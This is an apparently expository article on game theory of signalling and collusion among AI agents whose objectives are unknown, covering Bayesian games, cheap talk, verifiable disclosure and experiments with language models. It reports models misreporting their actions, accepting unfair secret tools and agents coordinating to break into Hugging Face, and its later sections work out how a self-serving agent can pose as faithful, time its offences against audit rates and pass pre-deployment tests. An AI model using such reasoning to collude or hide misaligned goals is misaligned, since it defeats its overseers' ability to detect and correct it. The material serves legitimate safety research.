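# Collusion and signalling among AI agents that do not know one another's objectives

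## What does it mean for AI agents not to know one another's objectives?

An AI agent is a program, now usually a large language model with access to tools, that pursues a task over many steps with little supervision. Companies increasingly run agents in groups that divide up work, trade and check each other's output. An agent in a group can usually see some of what the others do, but often not what they are trying to achieve, because their instructions may be confidential, they may have been trained elsewhere, or they may serve someone with other interests. This affects both signalling, in which an agent's actions and messages reveal its objective to others, and collusion, in which some agents coordinate for their own benefit against the people they work for or against outsiders. Economists and game theorists studied both problems among firms and bidders long before language models existed,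 and most of the concepts come from their work.

Suppose a company sets two agents, A and B, to check each other's code. In every round, each agent writes one piece of code and either accepts or flags the other's. The company is the principal, the party that sets the agents' task and rules. It awards 1 point for each piece of code that passes the check and a bounty of 0.2 points for each error caught. Half of all first attempts contain an error. Each agent may be faithful, meaning it wants the company to end up with correct code, or self-serving, meaning it wants points. Each agent knows its own objective but not the other's.

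### An unknown objective as a lottery

When agent A does not know agent B's objective, A's choice depends on what it thinks that objective is. It also depends on what A thinks B believes about A's objective, since B will act on that belief, and on what A thinks B believes about A's beliefs, and so on without end. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, explained that this regress left early game theory with no good way to handle such cases.

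Harsanyi dealt with this by adding a lottery before the game. Chance draws a type for each player from a probability distribution that all the players know, and each player learns only its own type. A type is a player's private knowledge about itself, which here mainly means its objective. The distribution supplies the prior, the probabilities an agent assigns to another's possible types before seeing it act. All the higher layers of belief can then be calculated from this one distribution. A's ignorance of B's goals becomes ignorance of the result of a draw, like a card player's ignorance of another's hand, which game theory could already analyse.

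The result is a Bayesian game. To write one down, a modeller lists five things:

- the players (A and B);
- the actions open to each (accept or flag);
- the types each may have (faithful or self-serving);
- the payoff to each player for every combination of actions and types;
- the prior over combinations of types (say, a 20% chance that any given agent is self-serving).

A strategy in such a game covers every type the player might have had, such as "flag errors if faithful, accept them if self-serving". A knows which half applies to it, but B doesn't and has to prepare for both. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. Harsanyi (1968), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players Part II*, showed that any Nash equilibrium of the lottery game yields an equilibrium of the original situation.

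### Learning an objective from behaviour

Suppose B later finds an error in its own code that A had accepted. B believes that a faithful agent flags 90% of errors and that a self-serving one, hoping for the same favour in return, flags only 30%. Bayes' rule weights each explanation by its prior probability and by how likely it made the observation:

P(self-serving | accepted) = (0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.14 / 0.22 ≈ 0.64

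So one accepted error raises B's suspicion from 20% to 64%, and a second raises it to 92% if the two slips are independent given A's type.

The result depends heavily on how often faithful agents miss errors. If they catch only half of them, the same observation raises B's estimate from 20% to only 26%, because incompetence now explains it almost as well. B may also know exactly what A wants and still be unsure whether A could have spotted the error (its abilities), whether a change in the specification had made the error harmless (a fact about the task) or whether A opened the file at all (a past action). Harsanyi reserved "incomplete information" for ignorance of the rules of the game, which include the players' payoffs and the strategies open to them. Ignorance of earlier moves is "imperfect information".

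Formally, uncertainty about abilities can be treated as uncertainty about payoffs, because a strategy that a player cannot use is equivalent to one that would always give it a terrible result. The difference still matters in practice, since a checker that cannot detect errors needs better tools, while one that ignores them to earn points may need different rules.

The 30% above was only B's guess. If a self-serving A knows how B will interpret an accepted error, it may prefer to flag more errors, which would make B's calculation wrong. Perfect Bayesian equilibrium, the usual solution for games in which players move in turn, rules out this mismatch by placing two requirements on strategies and beliefs. Each player must do the best it can at every point given its beliefs, and those beliefs must follow from the strategies by Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies.

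Bayes' rule does not always determine what B should believe. Suppose faithful agents never miss an error, and self-serving agents also flag every error because they fear what B would do otherwise. An accepted error then has probability zero, so applying the rule would mean dividing by zero, and B may believe anything about an agent that accepts one. If B would treat an accepted error as a sure sign of self-interest and report A to the company, that belief can be enough to keep A flagging errors, and so the belief is never tested. A game can therefore have several perfect Bayesian equilibria, some of which rest on beliefs that seem far-fetched.

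A signal is an action or message from which others can learn about the sender's type. Behaviour is separating when different types reveal themselves by acting differently, and pooling when they act alike and reveal nothing, as when everyone flags every error. A self-serving agent has a reason to pool whenever it would lose points by being exposed. The 90% and 30% in the first calculation fall between separating and pooling. Some signals require the sender to give something up, but A's bare assurance that it is faithful is cheap talk, because A gives up nothing to send it, it binds no one, and B cannot verify it.

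### Collusion and its neighbours

Collusion is coordination among some agents that benefits them against the interests of the principal or of third parties. In the example, two self-serving agents can collude by accepting everything, which earns each of them 1 point a round while the company ships broken code. If they instead check honestly and catch everything, each earns an average of 0.6 points a round, with 0.5 from its own code and 0.1 from bounties.

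In a single round the plan fails, because either agent can flag an error and collect the bounty as well. Over many rounds it can hold, provided each agent expects the other to return to honest checking after a flag. An agent that flags then gains 0.2 points now but loses 0.4 in every later round, so the plan holds if the agents value each round at least a third as much as the one before. The collusion is tacit when agents arrive at it by watching and responding to each other's actions, without an agreement.

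Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues (2023), in *Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems*, gave a general formal definition. Their setting is a partially observable stochastic game, in which the situation changes from step to step with the players' actions and with chance, and each player sees only part of it. A joint policy π contains one rule of behaviour for each player, and Uᵢ(π) is the total reward that player i can expect under it, with later rewards counting for less. Let C be a group of at least two colluders and V a group of at least one victim, with no overlap. A joint policy π′ is *weakly collusive* relative to a baseline π if and only if

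Uⱼ(π′) > Uⱼ(π) for every j in C, and Uᵢ(π′) < Uᵢ(π) for every i in V.

It is *strongly collusive* if, in addition, π and π′ are both Nash equilibria. If the game includes the company as a player with no moves, then for two self-serving agents, accepting everything is weakly collusive relative to honest checking. Adding the threat of retaliation makes it strongly collusive. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) test their language-model agents only for weak collusion because, they argue, such agents need not play equilibria.

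The definition deliberately leaves out secrecy and intention, since the harm is the same without them. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) objects that the definition still brings in intention by relying on the agents' utilities, which it takes as known, although it is unclear whether language models have consistent utilities. This is a serious difficulty for agents of unknown type. If A is faithful and accepted B's error out of carelessness, A gained nothing, so the same transcript no longer counts as collusion.

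The paper's own definition of collusion does not depend on the agents' utilities. A group colludes when its members have communicated, whether directly, through intermediaries or by observing each other's past actions, and then all take an action that an outside party, such as the platform's operator, classes as harmful. Ideally, the definition would also require that the communication caused the action, but the paper requires only correlation because testing for causation would mean rerunning events without the messages.

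Requiring communication helps to separate collusion from similar behaviour. Two self-serving agents that have never observed each other might both accept everything to save effort. If both come out ahead and the company loses, that counts as weak collusion, since the definition compares only payoffs. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) instead requires that the colluders earn more than in a Nash equilibrium, that a third party earn less than its Nash payoff, and that punishment of deviators sustain the arrangement. If the example had no bounty and checking took slight effort, this definition would no longer cover it, because each self-serving agent would accept everything anyway. The company's loss would come from its pay scheme rather than from collusion. *Mitigating collusive self-preference by redaction and paraphrasing* uses a looser definition, which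 counts any failure to keep to an assigned role that results from interaction with other agents, whether or not anyone gains.

Wanted cooperation is harder to distinguish from collusion. If A and B share a set of tests and both find errors faster, they coordinate and may both gain, but nobody loses. *Collusion is just cooperation that you don't like*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, describes a case that is awkward for the 2023 definition. An untrusted agent tries to hack a data centre, a monitor reports it to a human auditor, and the monitor and auditor shut the agent down. Under the definition, they have colluded against the agent, because they gain and it loses. The post concludes that no neutral definition exists. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Collusion*, a call for research proposals, likewise equates collusion with undesired cooperation.

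A commenter on the post suggests that collusion also requires secrecy. The reply cites a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents under evaluation coordinated on a message board and broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Investigators found that the agents rarely seemed motivated to hide from humans, yet people still called the incident collusion.

The post seems right that payoffs alone cannot settle the matter. Much of the judgement depends on the choice of baseline. If π is the conduct the principal's rules prescribe, then reporting the intruder is already part of π, and the puzzle is resolved. The drawback is that collusion is then always relative to somebody's rules.

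### Where a private objective comes from

Part of an agent's objective comes from its instructions. Zeng and Rudzicz had twelve models play multi-agent games and offered them secret tools, describing the tools as unfair to the other players. GPT-4.1 always accepted one of these tools, a stream of strategic hints, when it was instructed to maximise survival and points, but accepted it only 14% of the time without that instruction. Removing the instruction did not change the answers of the eight open-weight models, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused in both conditions. Since the models received the same instructions, the differences between them presumably come from training. Instructions can also conflict within a team. *Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that share a task while some pursue a secondary goal at its expense.

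An agent's objectives can also depend on its user. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) points out that different people may run copies of the same software to act on their behalf. These copies have the same training but may still have different objectives, because their users do.

Copies nonetheless tend to have correlated types, because if training made one of them self-serving, it probably did the same to the other. Harsanyi's model allows for this, since the lottery may draw the players' types jointly. If each agent still has a 20% chance of being self-serving and the draws are independent, both are self-serving 4% of the time. If A and B are copies, the figure might be 15%, with a 5% chance that only A is self-serving and a 5% chance that only B is. A self-serving A then puts the chance that B is self-serving at 75%, and a faithful A puts it at about 6%, so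 each agent can infer a good deal about the other from its own type. The company's risk of a self-serving pair is nearly four times what it would be with independent draws, although each agent's own chance of being self-serving is still 20%.

Conitzer and Oesterheld focus mainly on correlated *choices*. An agent facing its near-copy may reason that if it cooperates, the copy probably will too, and decision theorists dispute whether that is a good reason to cooperate. Correlated types don't raise this dispute, because reasoning about them takes only ordinary conditional probability.

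### When agents do not share a prior

The discussion so far has assumed a common prior, meaning that all players start from the same distribution over types and their beliefs differ only because each has seen its own draw. Harsanyi (1968), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by 'Bayesian' Players, Part III*, recommended this assumption unless there were special reasons not to make it. Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asked why economists who let each person have their own utility function would not also let them have their own probabilities.

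Hanson (2006) defends common priors in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* with the example of two astronomers who have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is finite. Neither can consistently believe that the disagreement is an accident of inheritance that could just as easily have gone the other way, because each has to believe that its own prior tracks the truth. Agents who agree enough about where their priors came from must therefore share a prior. By this argument, two AI agents that regard their training runs as equally reliable accidents should converge. But the argument assumes consistent reasoners, and developers do not train language models to be consistent in this way.

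Agents built by different developers and trained on different data may well start with very different estimates of how likely another agent is to be self-serving. Suppose A thinks there is a 5% chance that an agent like itself is self-serving and assumes that B thinks so too, but B puts the chance at 40%. Using the likelihoods from earlier, A expects that accepting one error will raise B's estimate to 27%, but it actually rises to 82%. If B reports any agent it thinks is more likely than not to be self-serving, it will report A, even though A had calculated that it would not be reported.

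Such games can still be modelled formally. Harsanyi credits Reinhard Selten with a version of the model that treats every possible type as a separate player, and it works even when no single distribution fits everyone's beliefs. But standard models, as Hanson notes, assume that every agent's prior is common knowledge, and A was wrong about B's prior.

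## When can an agent credibly show another what it wants?

A faithful agent may want to convince others who suspect it of self-interest, but a self-serving agent can offer the same assurances. An agent can credibly show its objective only by saying or doing something that an agent with a different objective would not or could not copy. The other agent may lose more by copying it than it would gain, it may want a different response, or the proof may be impossible to fake.

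### Costly signals

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) asked how employers can tell productive applicants from unproductive ones when both claim to be productive. Education can help employers tell them apart even if it teaches nothing useful, as long as productive people find it easier to complete.

The same reasoning applies to the two code checkers. Suppose that B will check A less closely if it believes A is faithful, and that this trust raises A's payoff by 6 whatever A's type. Each unit of some signal lowers a faithful agent's payoff by 1 and a self-serving agent's by 2. B trusts A if A sends at least s units, and not otherwise. A faithful agent is willing to send s units if 6 − s ≥ 0, and a self-serving agent gains nothing by sending them if 6 − 2s ≤ 0. Both conditions hold for any s from 3 to 6. At 4 units, for example, a faithful agent gains 2 by signalling and a self-serving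 agent would lose 2.

The signal fails if it is equally burdensome for both types, because an impostor will then send any signal a faithful agent will. It can also fail if the impostor has more to gain. A self-serving agent that values trust at G is deterred only if 2s ≥ G, but a faithful agent never sends more than 6 units, so no signal can separate the two types once G exceeds 12. This problem is realistic, since an agent that plans to abuse trust may well value it more than one that doesn't.

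Even when separation is possible, it may not happen. *On the Convergence of First-Order Methods in Signaling Games* (2026) includes a version in which a single yes-or-no signal can separate the types if sending it takes no more from the true type's payoff than trust adds, and no less from the impostor's. Under the same condition there is also a pooling equilibrium, which faithful agents may prefer. If B thinks 80% of agents are faithful and trusts them in proportion, an agent that sends nothing gets 0.8 × 6 = 4.8, whereas a faithful agent that separates itself gives up at least 3 of the 6 and so gets at most 3. *Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games* (2025) points out that separation looks odd when impostors are very rare. In this example, a faithful agent would still give up 3 to distinguish itself from impostors unless their share were exactly zero.

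It is not obvious what could serve as such a signal for an AI agent. Effort is a poor candidate, because a long, careful explanation takes a language model about the same amount of computation whatever its objective. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (2026) compares work that a sender produces with hard evidence, which is harder to substitute. Its model assumes that deterring impostors with hard evidence places a smaller burden on a sender that is what it claims to be. The least burdensome way for that sender to distinguish itself is then to use as much hard evidence as is available, up to the amount needed.

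Giving up reward looks more promising. A could offer to forgo its bounties. A faithful agent cares about correct code and would lose little, while a self-serving agent would lose what it wants, so the difference in loss comes directly from the difference in objectives. However, a self-serving agent may still make the offer if it expects the trust it gains to bring larger rewards later.

An agent can also back a claim with something it loses only if the claim proves false. Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, using a simulated marketplace where OpenAI's GPT-4o played all the buyers and sellers. Sellers chose both the true and the advertised quality of their goods, and buyers learned the true quality only after paying. A seller earned $4 from an honest sale of a high-quality item and $6 from passing off a low-quality item as high-quality.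 In one version of the market, sellers could back a high-quality claim with an $8 deposit. A buyer could challenge the claim for $1 and received the deposit if it was false, which left the dishonest seller with a loss of $2. With these payoffs, a false claim backed by a deposit earns less on average than an honest high-quality sale if buyers successfully challenge more than one in four such false claims.

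Over five runs of each version, the average number of counterfeit sales fell from 45.8 with ratings alone to 14.0 when deposits were added. The advantage nearly vanished when the researchers told sellers that they faced a price war (9.8 against 8.0). The experiment also doesn't isolate signalling, because sellers chose their quality and their claims together, and deposits may have made cheating less attractive. Deposits are harder to use for an agent's objective, because nobody can settle a bet on whether A is faithful by checking afterwards. A could stake points on the claim that B's code contains no error, because a company can eventually find out whether code works, just as a buyer can inspect a product after the sale.

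### Cheap talk

Suppose B relaxes its checks more after hearing "I am faithful" than after any other message. If both types of sender want relaxed checks, both will say it, so B learns nothing and has no reason to relax them. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) proves a version of this for a game in which every type of sender wants more cooperation from the receiver. If sending a message hurts one type slightly more than the other, that is enough for B to learn something.

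Free messages can be informative when different types want different responses. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how informative. Suppose A has reviewed a piece of software and privately knows what share t of the available testing time it needs, where every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. B decides how much testing, a, to carry out. B wants a to equal t, but A is more cautious and wants t + b. Both agents know the bias b. Their payoffs fall with the square of the distance from their ideals:

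B's payoff = −(a − t)², and A's payoff = −(a − t − b)².

A's ideal is t + b, so telling B the value of t also tells B what A wants. But A cannot credibly report the exact value of t. If B believed such reports, A would report t + b instead of t and get the amount of testing it wanted, so B would be wrong to believe them.

A can still send a vaguer message. Suppose it says "little" when t is below some cut c and "much" when t is above it. B's best response to each message is the middle of the corresponding range, which is c/2 or (1 + c)/2. When t is exactly c, A must be indifferent between the two responses, since otherwise it would want to move the cut. Its ideal therefore has to lie halfway between them:

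c + b = ½ × [c/2 + (1 + c)/2], which gives c = ½ − 2b.

At a bias of 0.1, the cut is at 0.3, and B responds with 0.15 to "little" and 0.65 to "much". If t is 0.2, A would like 0.3. Saying "little" gets A 0.15, which is closer to 0.3 than 0.65 is, so A has no reason to exaggerate. The message reduces B's expected squared error from about 0.083 to 0.031.

At a bias of 0.1, an equilibrium with three messages is impossible. The indifference condition at each cut requires every range to be 4b longer than the one below it, so the three ranges would have lengths ℓ, ℓ + 0.4 and ℓ + 0.8, which add up to more than 1 however small ℓ is. In general, N messages are possible only if 2bN(N − 1) < 1. As the bias grows, the cut between two messages moves down and reaches 0 at b = 0.25. At that bias or above, B learns nothing from A's words alone. An equilibrium in which B ignores A exists at any bias.

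The calculation depends on B knowing b, so it works better when B roughly understands A's leanings than when A's objective is unknown. If the objective is unknown, B has to judge both how much testing is needed and how far A is inclined to exaggerate from the same message.

Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, put eight language models in A's position, with a private value of t and a known bias. The models revealed far more than the theory allows. On a scale from 0 (no information) to 1 (full information), their messages averaged 0.82 at a bias of 0.12, compared with 0.18 in the most informative equilibrium. The averages exclude one model that often broke the required format. The models usually announced the true value plus their bias. Telling them to maximise their payoff rather than be honest made almost no difference.

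The models had little to gain from vagueness, so this may not reflect ingrained honesty. The researchers fitted the receiver, a statistical procedure, to each model's messages, so it learned to subtract the exaggeration. Against such a receiver, the sender loses less by revealing everything than by sending the vague equilibrium messages. At least some of the models could have been vague. When the researchers told Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash how many ranges the equilibrium contained, it named the correct range in 84 to 99% of its messages.

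### Proof that others can check

When an agent can withhold evidence but not forge it, its silence becomes informative. Milgrom (1981) showed in *Good News and Bad News* how this can force almost everyone to disclose, a process economists call unravelling. Suppose an auditor gives each agent a certificate that rates its faithfulness from 1 to 5, with all ratings equally common. If every agent kept its certificate to itself, others would assume the average rating of 3, so agents with a 4 or a 5 do better to show theirs. Others then infer that a silent agent has a 1, 2 or 3, with an average of 2, so agents with a 3 show theirs as well. The average among silent agents falls to 1.5, and agents with a 2 follow. Only agents with a 1 have nothing to gain by disclosing, so others can infer the rating of any agent that stays silent.

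Silence does not reliably reveal a self-serving agent if disclosure is burdensome or if others are unsure whether the agent has any evidence to disclose. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) notes both exceptions in reviewing earlier work. Suppose that 80% of agents are faithful but only half of those can prove it. The other half stay silent along with every self-serving agent, so the chance that a silent agent is self-serving is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.4), or about 33%. That is higher than the 20% among all agents, but far from proof. AI agents today are probably in this position most of the time, since few could prove their objectives even if they wanted to.

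Disclosure can also reveal too much. DiGiovanni and Clifton adapt an example in which country 1 offers country 2 a share of a disputed territory, and they go to war if country 2 refuses. Country 1 thinks country 2 is probably weak, so it makes a low offer, which country 2 rejects if it is strong. A strong country 2 could prevent the war by letting inspectors see its army. But the inspectors would also learn which of two sites is its weak point, and country 1 could then attack there. As long as country 1 has to guess the site, an attack is not worth the risk. Country 2 therefore keeps the inspectors out, and the war happens even though it could have proved its strength. A trading agent that showed its instructions to prove its good faith might similarly reveal the highest price it was allowed to pay.

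#### Programs that read each other

Software could in principle do better than countries by making its behaviour, and even its disclosures, depend on the other side's code. Tennenholtz (2004) explored the simpler case, where only behaviour depends on the code, in *Program Equilibrium*. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Tennenholtz has each player submit a program that can read the other player's program before choosing. One possible program cooperates if the other is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, they cooperate, and neither can gain by submitting a different one, because the other player's program would then defect.

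The two players do not need to trust each other's motives, since the code fixes what they will do. But the arrangement is brittle, because a program that behaves identically but contains an extra space would count as a defector. *Robust Program Equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2019) avoids this with a program that simulates the other one and copies what it does. To keep two such programs from simulating each other forever, each one cooperates without running the simulation in a small fraction of cases.

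These results concern players with no private information. DiGiovanni and Clifton extended them to players with private types. In their commitment games, each player learns its type and then submits a device, an abstract program that can respond to the other players' devices. The device chooses its owner's action and determines which other players learn its owner's type. It can withhold the type but cannot misstate it.

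By their main theorem, a set of payoffs can arise in equilibrium if and only if it is both feasible and interim individually rational:

- *Feasible* means that some joint plan produces these payoffs. The plan may depend on all the players' types and on a random signal that they all see.
- *Interim individually rational* means that each player, whatever its type, expects at least as much as it could secure if the others told each other their types, kept them from this player, and did their worst against it.

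The proof constructs the devices. With two players, A's device checks whether B has submitted the expected device. If so, it reveals A's type and carries out A's part of the plan. If not, it reveals nothing and punishes B. The second condition guarantees that B, whatever its type, does at least as well under the plan as under the punishment, so B has no reason to submit a different device.

An earlier theorem by Forges (2013) also required that no type of player could gain by posing as another. In some bargaining problems, no efficient outcome (one that cannot be improved for one player without hurting another) meets that requirement. Verified disclosure removes the requirement, because a player can no longer pose as another type. In the war example, country 2 could admit inspectors on condition that country 1 had already committed to split peacefully and not to launch a surprise attack.

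The assumptions are demanding. The players must share a prior over types, and their disclosures must be genuine. Their devices must bind them and be able to respond to one another. The devices must also all belong to the same plan, because each treats an unfamiliar device as a deviation. DiGiovanni and Clifton relax this last assumption with a program that, like Oesterheld's, simulates the others to see whether they disclose and cooperate. With a small probability ε, it discloses and cooperates unconditionally, which leaves it slightly exploitable. A player can gain at most u × [1/(1 − ε)² − 1] by deviating, where u is the largest payoff in the game. For ε = 1%, this is about 2% of u.

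#### How close neural networks come

DiGiovanni and Clifton wrote in 2023 that no existing AI system had the necessary transparency or power of commitment. One obstacle is showing that the code an agent shares is the code that governs its behaviour. Another is that reading the code may reveal the agent's private type before the other side has disclosed anything. They suggest storing private information in a separate module, or placing copies of both agents in a secure box where the copies can inspect each other but send out only what the agents' devices allow. They also think learned strategies could replace the hand-written parts of their program, but a neural network's commitments may be implicit in its parameters, where an agent from another developer may be unable to find them.

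Tennenholtz's test for identical code is probably the easiest condition for language models to meet. Two agents could compare their parameters and instructions without understanding them, provided that trustworthy hardware confirmed what each was running. Even then, identical models can respond differently because their outputs are usually partly random. An agent that finds a match also learns only that the other is like itself, which helps two self-serving agents as much as two faithful ones.

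Agents that are not copies of one another would have to rely on simulation. A program that recognised a simulation could cooperate in it and then defect in the real exchange, so DiGiovanni and Clifton hide the depth of the simulation from their programs. That depth would be much harder to hide from a language model, which might notice any small difference between a simulated conversation and a real one.

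If agents ever meet these conditions, colluders will benefit too. A self-serving agent could reveal its type only to agents whose programs had committed to colluding, which would remove much of the risk of making a collusive offer.

### What language models do with messages

For now, language-model agents mostly have to rely on words to show what they want. Experiments on how credible those words are have usually added messages to games with known payoffs, without giving the players private objectives. In *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, Taylor and Bergen (2025) told 18 models to earn as many points as possible in games with two players and two options. The model chose an option and wrote a message to the other player, who then chose. In the main game, the model won 20 points if the two choices matched, and the other player won 20 points if they differed. They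 ran each condition 144 times and counted how often a model's message misstated its own choice.

Eleven of the 18 models misreported significantly more often in this game than in one where every payoff was zero. The same eleven also misreported more often when the message came before the other player's choice than when it came too late to influence that choice. The instructions did not suggest deception. A reminder that lying is morally wrong significantly reduced misreporting in eight models and eliminated it in GPT-4 Turbo, but Llama 3 70B still misreported at a relatively high rate.

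The highest rate of misreporting was about 50%. With only two options, a message that is wrong half the time conveys no information, as cheap-talk theory predicts for players with directly opposed interests. Models with lower rates still revealed information to an opponent. Qwen and Mistral models with extra training in reasoning misreported far more often than the versions without it. Most of the 18 models date from 2024 and 2025, so today's models, which reason better, may well be more strategic in what they reveal.

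The models also misreported in Stag Hunt, a game in which both players do best when both cooperate, but either can play safe instead. In 244 trials a model announced the cooperative option and took the safe one, while the reverse happened in only 66. Taylor and Bergen suggest that models that doubted their partners may have been trying to encourage cooperation without relying on it, but also consider that the models may have had trouble with the numbers.

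In all these cases the models misreported an action, and their objective was never in doubt. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) has the same limitation. Pairs of small open-weight models (7 to 9 billion parameters) played ten rounds each of four games: the Prisoner's Dilemma, Stag Hunt, Snowdrift (in which each player would rather leave a shared chore to the other) and Harmony (in which cooperating is always best). Both players saw the payoffs. In half of the 19,200 pairings, each player sent the other one sentence before every round.

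The models changed their action between rounds 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with them. They also cooperated more and earned more when they could exchange messages. Much of the effect came from two models, Qwen and Granite, which switched in over 90% of rounds without messages. They switched in almost every round of Harmony, where switching makes no sense.

The researchers then replayed recorded games with altered messages to find out why talking helped. In Qwen, the partner's real message lowered the expected rate of switching by about 13 percentage points, but unrelated text lowered it by 7, so part of the steadying effect did not depend on what the partner said. In two other models, Gemma and Granite, the latest message by itself had little or no effect. Its wording mattered more in combination with the partner's record. Whether a selfish-sounding message steadied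 these models more than a friendly one depended on whether the partner had just cooperated.

Only *When Numbers Start Talking* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2026) gave the agents something like private objectives. Each agent had instructions to be either cooperative or selfish and knew the payoffs, but did not know the other agent's instructions. GPT-4o, Mistral Large, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3 each played against copies of itself in the same four kinds of game, for 26,880 games in total. Depending on the condition, the agents exchanged messages in English, exchanged lists of ten numbers, saw random numbers or had no contact.

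Talking in English had no consistent effect on cooperation. In single rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma between two selfish agents, it raised GPT-4o's cooperation rate from 0 to 14%. DeepSeek-V3 cooperated 33% of the time with English messages and 74% across all the other conditions.

The selfish agents did not always hide their selfishness. In one Prisoner's Dilemma exchange, a cooperative GPT-4o agent proposed the outcome best for both. The selfish agent replied that distrust was inherent in their situation and that each should minimise its own risk, then defected. A self-serving agent in the cheap-talk models would have claimed to be cooperative. The prompt probably explains the difference, because it told agents to stay in their assigned character, and a model could easily take that as a reason to sound selfish.

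Even the lists of numbers could reveal an agent's instructions. In single rounds of Snowdrift between a cooperative and a selfish GPT-4o agent, the most common exchange occurred in 18 of 50 games. The cooperative agent sent ten 3s, the reward for mutual cooperation, and the selfish agent replied with ten 5s, the reward for defecting against a cooperator. The first agent then cooperated and the second defected. In Stag Hunt, the cooperative agent most often sent 4s and the selfish one 3s, again in 18 of 50 games, but the cooperative agent went on to cooperate in only nine of them, so its numbers were some evidence of its instructions but did not predict its choice.

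Buscemi and colleagues also tested whether a receiver's choice depended on the most frequent number in the message, for each combination of model, game and pair of personalities. In single-round games, they found a significant association in 21 of 60 combinations when the sender had been told to communicate, in 23 of 57 when it had only been asked for random numbers, and in none of 53 when a computer had generated the numbers at random. Receivers therefore reacted to another model's numbers about as often whether or not it had been told to communicate. The test did not measure whether receivers had worked out if the sender was cooperative or selfish.

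## When does an agent hide its objective by behaving like the others?

A self-serving agent that imitates faithful ones, for instance by flagging every error, gives up immediate gains. It will therefore keep imitating them only while it expects larger gains later.

### Gaining now or waiting

Suppose A is self-serving and can gain g today by acting against the company's interests. If it does, the company catches and removes it with probability q. If A is still there tomorrow, it gets a larger opportunity worth D, and it values a gain tomorrow at a fraction d of the same gain today. A will take tomorrow's opportunity in any case, because by then it has nothing left to protect. Today it compares two payoffs:

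behaving faithfully = d × D, and acting on its objective = g + (1 − q) × d × D.

A does better by behaving faithfully if today's gain, g, is less than q × d × D, the loss it expects from risking removal. If q is 0.2, d is 0.9 and D is 10, the expected loss is 1.8, so A waits when g is 1 and reveals itself when g is 3.

At a gain of 1, the two types pool, so if the company began with a 20% suspicion that A was self-serving, a clean record leaves it at 20%. At a gain of 3, every self-serving agent acts and the company catches a fifth of them. A clean record then lowers the suspicion only to about 17%, because most self-serving agents still go uncaught.

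Under this condition, a higher detection rate for small offences can leave more self-serving agents in place. Suppose today's gain is 1 and the company catches only 5% of small offences. The expected loss is then 0.45, so self-serving agents take the gain, and the company removes 5% of them before the larger opportunity comes up. If the company raises the detection rate to 20%, the expected loss exceeds the gain, so self-serving agents don't commit small offences and all of them reach the larger opportunity with clean records.

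Whether this is a bad trade depends on what the company stands to lose. If it loses exactly what A gains, a self-serving agent does damage of 1 + 0.95 × 10 = 10.5 under the lax audits and 10 under the strict ones, so the strict audits are slightly better. But if the second offence does damage of 100, the totals are 96 under the lax audits and 100 under the strict ones. The company then does best by catching slightly under 11% of small offences, the most it can catch while self-serving agents still take the risk. Auditing important work discourages the disguise, because it lowers D and gives A less to wait for. If D falls to 5, A reveals itself for a gain of 1 even when the company catches 20% of small offences.

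All this assumes that A can tell the small matter from the large one. Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, analyse the case where it can't. In their model, a principal tests an AI before deciding whether to deploy it. If the AI can recognise a test, a misaligned one behaves well until deployment and the test is useless. If tests look just like the real task and the AI remembers nothing between them, a misaligned one has to misbehave equally often in both. Some misaligned AIs then reveal themselves during testing, and those that pass still behave well part of the time once deployed.

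*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) gives a numerical example of a coding assistant that faces 1,000 tests and then 10,000 real tasks. The company deploys it only if it passes every test. A misaligned assistant gains 1 for each security hole it plants in real use and nothing otherwise. Its best policy is to misbehave about once in a thousand tasks, which gives it a 37% chance of passing and leads to about ten security holes if it passes. However, if real use is likely enough to contain an unmistakable sign that it is real, the assistant may do best to comply until it sees one, in which case more tests would not expose it.

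### Partial pooling

So far, A could count on tomorrow's opportunity as long as the company didn't catch it. But often the company will hand over important work only if A's record is convincing enough. Suppose the company notices every offence, so q is 1. It starts out 80% sure that an agent is faithful and wants to be at least 90% sure. Today's gain is again 1.

If every self-serving agent behaved well, a clean record would leave the company at 80%. It would give nobody the important work, and the self-serving agents would have nothing to wait for. If none of them behaved well, a clean record would prove that an agent was faithful, and a self-serving agent would want one. In equilibrium, each self-serving agent therefore behaves well with some probability m, which makes a clean record exactly good enough:

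0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2m) = 0.9, which gives m ≈ 0.44.

At 90% the company is indifferent, so it can give the work to some agents with clean records and not to others. If it chooses one in nine, a self-serving agent expects 1/9 × 0.9 × 10 = 1 from waiting, the same as from acting today, so it is willing to randomise between the two. This is partial pooling, also called a semi-separating equilibrium. A clean record now halves the company's suspicion, from 20% to 10%.

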